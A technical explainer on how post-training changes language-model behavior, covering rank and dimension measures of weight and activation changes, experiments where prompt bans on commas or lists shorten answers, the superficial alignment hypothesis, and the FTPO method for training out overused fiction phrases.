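# Low-rank and low-dimensional structure of behavioral changes from post-training

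## Post-training and four ways to count its dimensions

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers first train it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which continues documents but has no particular tendency to answer people. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, outputs George W. Bush's name and then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model, outputs only Bush's name and the dates of his presidency.

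Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It changes the model's tone, its formatting, how readily it refuses requests, and its persona, meaning the character it speaks as. Several research groups have reproduced parts of this change with one vector or a very small update to the weights, while others have found changes inside the model spread over nearly every available direction. Some of this disagreement is real, and some arises because researchers use "dimension" for at least four different quantities.

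### Three ways to train an assistant

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives that answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. It minimizes

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. This is the pretraining loss on new data, Lambert points out, except that developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to answer and not to imitate users. Every token of the example counts. If the examples are full of bulleted lists, then lists are part of what the model learns.

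Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, works from pairs of answers to the same prompt: a preferred one, $y_w$, and a dispreferred one, $y_l$. For each pair the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model the run starts from, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The shift $s(y)$ measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's probability relative to the reference. At the start both shifts are zero, so the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. It falls as the preferred answer's shift rises above the dispreferred answer's. Because the loss depends only on the difference between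 the shifts, it can fall while both answers become less likely, provided the dispreferred answer's shift falls further.

The DPO loss is derived from the objective of earlier preference training, which maximized a reward $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The best possible model under that objective has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry model, the standard model of pairwise choice, the probability of preferring one answer over another is $\sigma$ of the difference in their rewards. The prompt term cancels in that difference, leaving the expression in the loss. DPO therefore needs no separately trained reward model.

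Reinforcement learning (RL) does without example answers. The model writes its own, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores them. In the simplest version, training moves the weights in proportion to

$$A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where the gradient is the change in weights that would make the answer more likely, and $A$, the advantage, is how much better the answer scored than average. Good answers become more likely and bad ones less so.

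All three procedures change the numbers in the network's weight matrices but not its architecture. Researchers can study the change by examining the weights or their effect on the model's internal state as it runs.

### Activations and directions

At each layer, a model represents every token as a vector of numbers called an activation. *VIAS* (2026) describes the activation as a running representation that each layer takes as input and adds to, with the result used to choose the next token. In models with about 8 billion weights, the vector often has 4,096 entries, so an activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

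A direction is a vector $v$ in that space, scaled to length 1 for convenience. The projection of an activation $h$ onto it is the dot product $v \cdot h$, a single number that measures how far $h$ lies along $v$. Much research on model internals assumes that features of the text, such as its language or sentiment, correspond at least approximately to directions. Under that assumption, the projection onto a feature's direction measures how strongly the feature is present.

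Researchers usually find such a direction by subtracting one average activation from another. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) finds a direction for truth by taking the average activation on true statements and subtracting the average on false ones, $\mu^+ - \mu^-$. If the two averages were (3, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), the difference of means would be (2, 0, 0). The refusal direction comes from the same subtraction with harmful and harmless requests, and the Assistant Axis from the default assistant and the average of many role-played characters. Steering adds the vector to activations while the model runs, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, without changing any weights, and $v$ is then called a steering vector. When $v$ keeps its original length, as in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), $\alpha = 1$ moves an activation by the distance between the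 two averages.

A difference of means is always a single vector. If two groups of prompts differ in forty unrelated ways, that vector is the sum of all forty average differences. So finding a direction for a behavior such as refusal is no evidence that the behavior is one-dimensional. The evidence has to come from what happens when someone adds or removes the direction.

Principal components come closer to counting dimensions. The first principal component of a set of activations is the direction along which they vary most around their average. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. If the first two account for 95% of the variance, the activations lie close to a plane. That percentage depends on the chosen activations as well as the model, so a more varied set of prompts can lower it.

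### The weight change as a matrix

A weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $x$ into an output $Wx$. Subtracting the matrix before training from the matrix after it gives the weight change, $\Delta W = W_1 - W_0$, and the trained layer's output differs from the old one by $\Delta W x$. Any such matrix splits into a sum of simple pieces,

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

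In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) interpret a weight matrix's $v_i$ as a direction the layer reads from, $u_i$ as a direction it writes to, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ (a number, not the logistic function) as the gain between them. The same interpretation applies to changes in weight matrices.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, which is also the number of independent directions in its output. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) note in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* that a tiny perturbation can change the rank. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights also nearly always gives full rank. Researchers therefore use measures that are less sensitive to small singular values, such as the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. For singular values 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., the rank grows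 with the size of the matrix, while the stable rank stays below 4/3.

These measures can differ widely for the same matrix. A change with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has a rank of 101 but a stable rank of (100 + 100)/100 = 2. A third common measure, the number of directions that hold 90% of the summed squares, gives 81. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, attributes many contradictory descriptions of fine-tuning to these differences, since a matrix with a few strong directions and a long weak tail is high-rank by one measure and concentrated by another. Altaf also calls for a comparison with noise. A large square matrix of random numbers has a stable rank of about a quarter of its size, so for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a stable rank of 1,000 is close to what noise would produce and 40 is far below it.

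Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fixes the rank in advance. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze $W$ and train two thin matrices whose product they add to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, $B$ has 4,096 rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns, and $BA$ has rank at most $r$. Full fine-tuning of that matrix trains 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA at rank 1 trains 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192, or 1/2,048 as many.

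The same framework covers steering. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write a layer as $Wh + b$, where $b$ is a constant vector called the bias. Fine-tuning changes $W$ and perhaps $b$, LoRA changes $W$ by $BA$, and a steering vector changes only $b$. So steering shifts the layer's output by the same vector for every input, while the shift from LoRA depends on the input.

### Four counts

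The number of trained values describes the training procedure. Intrinsic dimension is one such count. It is the smallest number of trainable values in a random subspace of the weights that reaches a set share of full fine-tuning's performance. The number of trained values can be large even when the rank is small. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that rank-1 LoRA on Llama 3 8B trains about 3 million values, because the model has hundreds of matrices and each gets its own pair of vectors. The paper's method, TinyLoRA, can train far fewer values because it fixes random matrices beforehand and trains only the coefficients that combine them. If all the adapted matrices share a single coefficient, training that one number changes all of them.

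The rank of the weight change is measured separately for each matrix. With LoRA, the researcher also sets the maximum rank in advance. If a rank-1 run succeeds, then rank 1 is enough to produce that behavior, but full fine-tuning might still produce a change of higher rank.

To count the directions in which activations shift, a researcher runs the same prompts through the model before and after training and subtracts one set of activations from the other. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) averages these differences into a mean shift, which is again a single vector by construction. Counting directions requires keeping the differences separate and finding how many independent directions are needed to describe them. Ordinary principal component analysis can mislead because it subtracts the mean first. If training moved every activation by the same vector, this subtraction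 leaves nothing, so the analysis finds zero dimensions instead of one, however large the shift.

One way to count dimensions is to score a model's outputs on traits such as answer length, commas per sentence, and the share of requests refused, then count how many of these scores change independently. If every training step that lengthens the answers also adds headings and warmth in fixed proportion, then length, headings, and warmth count as one dimension.

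### The counts in a two-dimensional model

The counts can differ even in a model whose activations have two entries. Suppose its behavior depends only on the first entry, which might set how formal its replies are.

Suppose the weight change is $b a^\top$, with $b = (2, 1)$ and $a = (1, 3)$. For an input $x$, it shifts the output by $b$ times the number $a \cdot x$. For the input (1, 0), that number is 1 and the shift is (2, 1). For (0, 1), it is 3 and the shift is (6, 3). For (3, −1), it is 0 and the output doesn't shift. A rank-one change always shifts the output along $b$, by an amount that depends on the input. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) records $a \cdot x$ for each adapted matrix as the model runs.

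Suppose the weight change is $cM$, where $c$ is the only trained number and $M$ is a fixed matrix that rotates any vector by 90 degrees, so that (1, 0) goes to (0, 1) and (0, 1) goes to (−1, 0). With $c = 0.5$, the change has rank 2, the maximum, and its stable rank is also 2. But for the inputs (1, 0), (2, 0) and (5, 0), the outputs shift by (0, 0.5), (0, 1) and (0, 2.5), which all lie on one line. The full-rank change looks one-dimensional here because the inputs also lie on one line. An input such as (0, 1), whose output shifts by (−0.5, 0), reveals the other direction.

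| Change | Values trained | Rank of weight change | Directions of activation shift | Dimensions of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b a^\top$, all entries trained | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $cM$, tested on (1, 0), (2, 0), (5, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| $cM$, tested on (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Steering by (2, 1), a difference of means | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Real prompts are never perfectly aligned, but test questions in one language and one chat format may share much of their activation, and Xu and colleagues cite work suggesting that activations generally occupy a small part of the available space. A narrow test set can therefore make almost any weight change look simpler than it is.

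The count can also depend on the layer. The network applies nonlinear functions between layers, so a shift along a single line at layer 10 may spread into many directions by layer 20. A push along one direction can also change behavior in more than one way. A small push might only make the tone warmer, while a larger push along the same direction also makes the model start refusing. If we plot tone against refusals, the path bends, so a count of independent scores would be two.

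## What happens when a prompt forbids a trained habit

People who dislike one of an assistant's habits usually start by forbidding it in the prompt. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) measured how such a ban affects the rest of the answer. The models mostly followed the ban, but their answers became much shorter and covered less. Punctuation and depth of explanation both fell, although they are scored separately and nothing in the request links them.

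### Eight bans and their cost

The researchers wrote 40 questions that call for several paragraphs, such as how vaccines work or how to start a small business. Seven tuned models answered each question with and without each of eight bans, which were added to the question as a single sentence, such as "Do not use any commas in your response." Six of the models were open-weight models (which anyone can download) with 7 to 70 billion weights, and the seventh was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

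A judge model then received the free answer and the restricted answer side by side, in random order, and scored each from 1 to 10 for how thoroughly it covered the topic. Restricted answers scored 14% to 48% lower, depending on the model and the judge. Scores fell least for Mistral 7B and most for Qwen 2.5 7B. They fell 35% for Llama 3.3 70B, more than the 26% for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Ten people with scientific or technical training rated 960 pairs from three of the models, without knowing which answer was restricted, and found similar losses. The raters' scores for coverage and helpfulness fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as those for concision and readability.

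When the judge scored Llama's answers one at a time, the restricted ones came out only 3.5% worse, but when it compared them side by side, the gap was 23%. A short, fluent answer looks fine when there is no fuller one to compare it with.

The researchers also checked whether the restricted answers gave the same content in fewer words. GPT-4o split the free answers to eight of the questions into separate factual claims and found 49.8% of those claims in the restricted answers. This figure lacks a baseline, because the study does not report how many claims two free answers to the same question would share. Ordinary variation between answers probably explains a good part of the missing half. Mistral's answers under the ban on lists contained only 59% of the original claims, even though they were 5% longer than the free answers on those eight questions and one judge rated them 5% more comprehensive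 across all 40. The comprehensiveness ratings are therefore better evidence of a real loss.

### Base models under the same bans

Three base models served as controls. The table gives the percentage change in comprehensiveness under each ban, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Ban | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | Qwen 2.5 7B, base | Qwen 2.5 7B, tuned | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, tuned |
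|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | −18 | −31 | −2 | −71 | −8 | −24 |
| Colons | −9 | −28 | +4 | −44 | −11 | −17 |
| Semicolons | −20 | −26 | +7 | −41 | −10 | −13 |
| Lists | +12 | −17 | +16 | −18 | −6 | −3 |
| The word "the" | −23 | −24 | +5 | −51 | −24 | −20 |
| Linking words ("however", "therefore") | −3 | −22 | −6 | −36 | +1 | −16 |
| Commas and colons | −14 | −32 | +6 | −71 | −15 | −35 |
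| Commas and lists | +17 | −27 | +28 | −51 | −16 | −11 |
| All eight | −8 | −26 | +7 | −48 | −11 | −17 |

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that post-training creates the fragility, but their evidence is much stronger for Qwen than for Mistral. The same bans slightly improved the Qwen base model's answers and halved the tuned model's scores. Mistral's base model already lost points under the bans, and post-training added six points to that loss. Under three of the eight bans, the Mistral base model lost more than the tuned one. The base models also started from scores of about 6, compared with 8 or 9 for the tuned models, so their scores had less room to drop.

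### When the habit gives way and when it persists

Prompts that banned a trained habit suppressed most of the habits in this experiment, but the content of the answers got worse. In automatic checks on two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B obeyed the bans 94% of the time on average and Qwen 2.5 7B 96%. Under the comma ban, 99% of Llama's answers contained no comma.

The one clear exception was Llama, which obeyed the ban on colons only 66% of the time because it kept writing headings such as "Step 1:". *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) found a more persistent habit in essays by twelve tuned models. A request for plain prose removed nearly all markdown, the notation that produces headings, bold text and lists. But GPT-4.1 still wrote 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words, down from 10.6, while a sample of human essays averaged 3.2. Freeburg argues that a request for prose does not cover em dashes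 because they are legitimate punctuation. This explanation is incomplete, since some models kept using em dashes even when the prompt banned them by name.

OpenAI announced only in November 2025 that ChatGPT would follow a rule against em dashes, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters*. Users had to put the rule in their saved settings, and the same request in an ordinary message might still fail. Training can remove the habit altogether. Freeburg counted 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words from the base Llama 3.1 8B and none from the tuned version.

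Some bans fail because the question itself makes the banned word by far the most likely answer, not because of trained style. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) uses the example of asking for the capital of France while forbidding the word "Paris". Models often produce the word anyway.

The claim that habits resist prompting covers two problems. Sometimes the prompt fails to remove the habit, as with GPT-4.1's em dashes, and sometimes it also removes something the user wanted to keep. A check that only counts commas would record the second outcome as a success.

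### Answering first and rewriting afterwards

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested whether the models are able to write a long explanation without commas. They used ten questions and two bans, one on commas and one on the word "the". The model first answered freely, then rewrote its own answer to comply with the ban.

In one example, Qwen was asked how vaccines work. With no words banned, it wrote 402 words with seven numbered steps. When the prompt banned the word "the", it wrote a single 55-word paragraph. Rewriting that first answer under the same ban produced 323 words and kept all seven steps.

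On average, Llama's answers were 49% as long as they were without the ban when the original prompt included it, and 96% as long when a second pass rewrote the answer to follow it. The figures were 52% and 91% for Mistral, and 13% and 59% for Qwen. Qwen's answers recovered least under the comma ban, where the rewritten answers were 40% of the original length.

Llama and Mistral, then, can write long answers that obey the ban, so inability explains little of their loss. It may explain a fair amount of Qwen's loss when commas are banned. The study calls the rest a planning failure, meaning that the model could write a longer answer but starts on a short one anyway. But the test doesn't completely isolate planning. The rewrite instruction also asked the model to stay comprehensive, which the one-pass prompt did not, so some of the recovery may come from that request. Rewriting is also easier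 than answering because the draft already supplies the content and its order. The test also measured recovery in words rather than claims.

A second check used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a given model, averaged over its tokens. If long prose without commas were very unnatural, its perplexity under the base model would be far higher than that of ordinary prose. The rewritten answers had 1.15 times the perplexity of the free ones for Llama, 1.5 times for Mistral and 2.5 times for Qwen. Qwen's collapsed answers had slightly higher perplexity than its long rewrites (5.6 against 5.1), so a preference for probable text does not explain why they were short.

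### Predicting length before the first word

If the prompt already determines that the answer will be short, a trace of this should exist in the activations before the model writes anything. The researchers looked for it with a linear probe, a regression that predicts a quantity from an activation:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + c.$$

Here $h$ is the activation at the last token of the prompt, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted length of the answer, and fitting the probe means choosing the vector $w$ and the constant $c$. The measure of success is

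$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y$ is the true length and $\bar{y}$ the average length. Perfect predictions give 1, always guessing the average gives 0, and anything worse than that gives a negative number.

At the best layer, $R^2$ on held-out prompts was 0.51 for Mistral, 0.75 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.85 for OLMo 3 7B, 0.93 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.94 for Qwen3 30B. In the base models it was below zero at every layer, including values of −4.04 for Llama and −0.59 for Qwen. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues infer that post-training introduced the internal structure behind the collapse.

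The probe results support a weaker conclusion. The researchers used three versions of each question: one with no restriction, one that banned commas and one that banned "the". A probe that detected only whether there was a ban would predict answer length well wherever bans shorten answers a lot. Suppose free answers average 400 words and restricted ones 50, with a standard deviation of 60 words within each group. Guessing 400 or 50 from the ban alone then gives an $R^2$ of 0.88. If the probes worked this way, $R^2$ should also be higher in models that lose more under a ban, and it was higher in those models across the five tuned models. The base probes were also at a disadvantage because the researchers fitted thousands of weights to 30 samples instead of 120.

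Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had already probed for answer length on requests without bans in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. The probes' predictions correlated strongly with the true length in tuned models, and more weakly but still positively in base models. Predictions can correlate positively with the true length and still have a negative $R^2$, because correlation ignores errors of scale. Post-training therefore seems to strengthen a signal that base models already carry.

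Like a difference of means, $w$ is a single vector by construction, so a successful probe also does not show that the behavior is one-dimensional. Even with an $R^2$ of 1, $w$ could combine separate directions for the topic, the level of detail requested and the presence of a ban. Dong and colleagues used small neural networks as probes, and for length these improved until they had about 16 hidden units, each with its own direction. This does not mean that length has 16 dimensions, because several units can together trace a single curve. A more direct test would be to push activations along $w$ and see whether the answers change length, but the study of bans did not do this.

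### Why a harmless sentence shortens the answer

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues attribute the loss to templates. They argue that post-training teaches a model a narrow set of formats for good answers, so the model has no other way to be thorough when a prompt bans a token those formats need. As evidence, they report that banning openers such as "Certainly!" or "Great question!" cut Qwen's answers from 448 words to 113. They suggest that the opener triggers the detailed answer.

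Some of their results fit this account poorly. Few explanations depend on semicolons, yet Qwen lost 41% when semicolons were banned. Qwen's unrestricted answer about vaccines begins "Vaccines work by stimulating the immune system", so it has no opener for a ban to remove. In such cases the ban shortens the answer without blocking anything the unrestricted answer needed.

In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had solved and drew five requirements from its correct answer, such as the word count, a keyword or the method. They added these requirements to the problem and ran the model again. Its first answer already satisfied all five, so the requirements did not rule out a correct solution. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 91% of the problems the second time, GPT-4.1 mini 76% and Qwen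 2.5 7B 65%.

Part of this loss comes simply from changing the prompt. When Qi and colleagues padded math problems to the length of the prompts with requirements, but added no requirements, Llama 3.1 8B solved 93% of the problems it had solved before, compared with 87% when requirements were added. More than half of the model's loss in math therefore appeared without any requirement. The rest suggests that a restriction can hurt performance just by being in the prompt. Post-training data may pair restrictive requests with short, plain answers, which would make such answers more likely after any ban, but neither study tested this.

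### Whether newer models lose as much

The seven models in the comma experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and the best evidence on later models concerns formats. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, asked ten models to answer math, science and logic questions in formats such as JSON. The request alone lowered average accuracy in all six open-weight models, by 1 to 7 percentage points. GPT-5 nano lost 5 points, but its successor, GPT-5.4 nano, gained 2.5, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast also did slightly better with a format. Letting the open-weight models answer freely and then reformat in a second pass recovered most of the loss, much as in the two-pass test. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) likewise found that the same format request can leave strong models unaffected and badly hurt weaker ones.

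This makes it likely that newer closed models handle restrictions better. They may still write less detailed explanations under a comma ban, because the format tests scored whether answers were right, and an answer can lose half its detail and remain right. GPT-4o-mini, also a closed model, lost 31% of its comprehensiveness under word bans. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the stronger models of late 2025, still lost some accuracy when Qi and colleagues added requirements that its own answers had already met.

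### Assistant style from context alone

Prompts seem much more effective at giving a base model the style of an assistant than at suppressing a trained habit. Work on this began in 2023, when Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by training a base model on only 1,000 example answers. LIMA followed instructions well, which led them to propose the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and post-training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users" (quoted in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026).

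Later in 2023, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* got base models to reply much like assistants without any training. Its method, URIAL, places a fixed text, which explains the task and gives some example answers, before the user's question. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) compared base models prompted this way with their official tuned versions on a benchmark of two-turn conversations. The prompted models were competitive on the first turn, although most still scored lower. They were clearly worse on the second turn, perhaps because the prompt contained no example of a longer conversation.

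In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured how many plausible next tokens a model has at each step, using the exponential of the average entropy. Tuned models had two to five times fewer than base models. The difference was greatest at the start of an answer, where the number could fall from 12 to 1.2. Starting a base model's answer with a short phrase in the style of a tuned model narrowed its choices too. The researchers suggest that post-training mainly steers answers toward openings like "Sure", which lead into predictable continuations that the base model already had. The assistant's character also partly predates post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that steering base models toward the assistant made them describe themselves as helpful human types.

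A prompt can easily install a style, but using one to remove a habit also shortens the answers. This may be partly because URIAL's prompt contains complete answers to imitate, while a ban only specifies what to leave out. The two-pass test also puts a complete answer into the context, and most of the lost length comes back.

### Tests of the superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis is hard to test without a definition of "superficial". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines it as whatever a base model gains from retraining only its output layer, the final matrix that turns activations into scores for the next token. Retraining that layer was enough to make the model safe and non-toxic, but the model still trailed the fully tuned one on math and truthfulness.

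Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that knowledge can be present in a base model without being readable by its output layer. They measure information instead. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define the complexity

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P, \theta) \geq \delta\,\},$$

the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can use the model. The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a small adapter. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the experiments give upper bounds.

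The base models solved between 3% and 30% of a set of grade-school math problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72%. The best scores on following precise instructions required a larger program, about 1.25 megabytes. Prompts gave modest gains at the smallest program sizes, training on a few examples did better at medium sizes, and LoRA adapters reached the highest scores at the largest sizes.

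Post-training greatly reduced the amount of information needed to reach these abilities. The base version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, needed about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best math score, while the tuned models gained little beyond about 10,000 bits. This supports a modest form of the hypothesis, in which pretraining supplies the ability and post-training makes it easy to elicit. However, the two tasks were in the post-training data, which may account for part of the effect. The number of bits also doesn't determine the number of dimensions. A 500-byte prompt could shift activations in a hundred directions, while a single steering vector with 4,096 entries takes up 8 kilobytes at 16-bit precision.

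Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found that tuned chat models favor harmless tasks over harmful ones even when predicting what the user will write next. In base models this preference was small or close to zero. It was stronger in larger tuned models, and Nguyen could shift it with narrow fine-tuning that never trained on the user's side of the conversation. Format cannot easily explain this effect, because if the assistant were only a style of reply, its preferences should not affect predictions of the user's messages.

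## Training out stock phrases, length and list formatting

Banning a habit in the prompt often shortens the answer or strips out content. Training can remove many of the same habits with less of this damage, sometimes with only a few hundred examples. Wordiness and stock phrases may take different numbers of dimensions to change, because wordiness is a single tendency that affects nearly every answer, while the use of stock phrases is thousands of small tendencies that different contexts set off.

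### Measuring overused phrases

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, set out to remove the phrases that make model-written fiction easy to recognize. They had each model write 2,000 pieces from creative-writing prompts on Reddit. For every word and every two- or three-word phrase $p$, they then divided its frequency in the model's text by its frequency in human text:

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}.$$

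In text from gemma-3-12b, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as common as in human writing. The phrase "heart hammered ribs", which omits small connecting words, was 1,192 times as common.

The largest ratios are partly due to tiny denominators, since almost no human writer uses the name Elara. The human frequencies for single words also come from a general word list, so a verb like "stammered" (2,043 times) would score high in human novels too. The ratios for phrases are more reliable because their baseline is Reddit fiction and old books. Some of the habits are widespread. "Flickered" was among the 120 most overused words in 66 of 67 models.

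### Training on one token at a time

Paech and colleagues collect training examples with a program that checks for banned patterns as the model generates text. When one appears, the program returns to the token where the pattern began, lowers that token's probability and samples again. This removes every banned pattern without training, but the backtracking slows generation by 69% to 96%.

Each return also produces a training example. Suppose a story opens with "Once upon a time, Princess" and the model continues with "Elara". The example contains the text up to "Princess", the rejected token "Elara", and several chosen tokens that would also have fit, such as "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

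Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) trains on that one position. It works on logits, the raw scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. Write $y[t]$ for the logit of token $t$, $r$ for the rejected token and $C$ for the set of chosen ones. The main part of the loss pushes each chosen token above the rejected one by a margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_{c \in C} w_c \log\big(1 + e^{\,m - \Delta_c}\big)}{\sum_{c \in C} w_c}, \qquad \Delta_c = y[c] - y[r].$$

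The weight $w_c$ is $(m - \Delta_c)/m$, clipped to between 0 and 1. With the default margin of $m = 2$, if "Nadia" is 3 points below "Elara", its weight is 1 and its penalty is about 5. If "Nadia" is 1 point ahead, its weight is 0.5 and its penalty is 1.3. At 2 points ahead, its weight is 0 and it no longer contributes to the loss.

The other two parts keep the logits near their original values $y_{\text{ref}}$. One covers the set $T$ of chosen and rejected tokens, and the other covers the set $N$ of all remaining tokens in the vocabulary:

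$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max\big(|y[j] - y_{\text{ref}}[j]| - \tau,\, 0\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{nontarget}} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} \big(y[j] - y_{\text{ref}}[j]\big)^2.$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, the chosen and rejected logits can move by up to 0.5 without penalty, while any movement in the others is penalized. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{nontarget}}$.

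DPO has no such stopping point, and it places no direct limit on any other token. When Paech and colleagues effectively disabled the stopping point in FTPO, the model dropped 98% of its stock phrases but also began repeating single words, and its writing score fell from 68 to 20.

### Results on lists of up to 8,000 patterns

Paech and colleagues trained gemma-3-12b with FTPO and with DPO on the same pairs. GPT-5 graded the writing out of 100. The diversity score measures how varied the vocabulary is, with the untrained model's score set to 100.

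| Training | Patterns on the list | Reduction in banned patterns | Writing quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

FTPO never lowered writing quality by more than 1%. DPO lowered it by 5 to 13 points by these scores, though Paech and colleagues report a loss of 6 to 15 points in their text. The gap between the two methods was wider on stories of about 30,000 tokens, where the untrained model scored 51, the FTPO models 48 to 52 and the DPO models 27 to 37.

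Part of DPO's damage comes from the value of $\beta$, which was 0.1 in these runs. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns and $\beta = 1$, DPO lost less than 1% in quality but removed only 75% of the banned patterns, compared with 94% for FTPO. On this task, DPO has to give up some quality to remove more patterns, while FTPO removes most of them with little loss of quality.

The writing score covers spelling, coherence and repetition within a story, so it would not detect a model that replaced the name "Elara" with "Isolde" in every story. The researchers' software runs at least two rounds of searches for overused phrases because new ones emerge once the original ones are banned.

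### Whether thousands of phrase habits can be low-rank

FTPO trained only the last five layers and the output layer, but its LoRA adapter still contains more than 100 million trained values. Paech and colleagues used a rank of 256 because they found that a high rank let training reach its target with less damage. They give no scores for lower ranks, so the size of this benefit is unknown. Gemma's activations have 3,840 entries, so 256 is one fifteenth of the maximum rank for most of the trained matrices.

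The output layer shows why rank might matter here. For a final activation $h$, a rank-one change $b a^\top$ to that layer's matrix adds

$$b_t\,(a \cdot h)$$

to the logit of token $t$. Since $b$ has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, a single direction can lower thousands of tokens at once. But $a \cdot h$ is one number, so all those tokens must fall on the same occasions and in fixed proportions.

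A story loses little if a name like "Elara" becomes unlikely everywhere, but other stock phrases begin with tokens that ordinary writing uses all the time. "Voice barely above a whisper" begins with "voice", and banning "catatonic" can suppress the token "cat". Paech and colleagues also tried a method simpler than any rank-one change, lowering the logits of banned patterns' first tokens by the same amount in every context. With 8,000 patterns, writing quality fell to 28.

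To make "voice" less likely only when the cliché is coming, the model has to distinguish those contexts from ordinary ones, and each new kind of context may require another direction. This suggests that phrase habits need more dimensions than a habit like wordiness. They need far fewer than one dimension each, though, because many patterns share a context, as "voice barely whisper" and "voice barely audible" do. At rank 256, FTPO removed 83% of the occurrences of 8,000 patterns, which is about 31 patterns for each direction available in a matrix.

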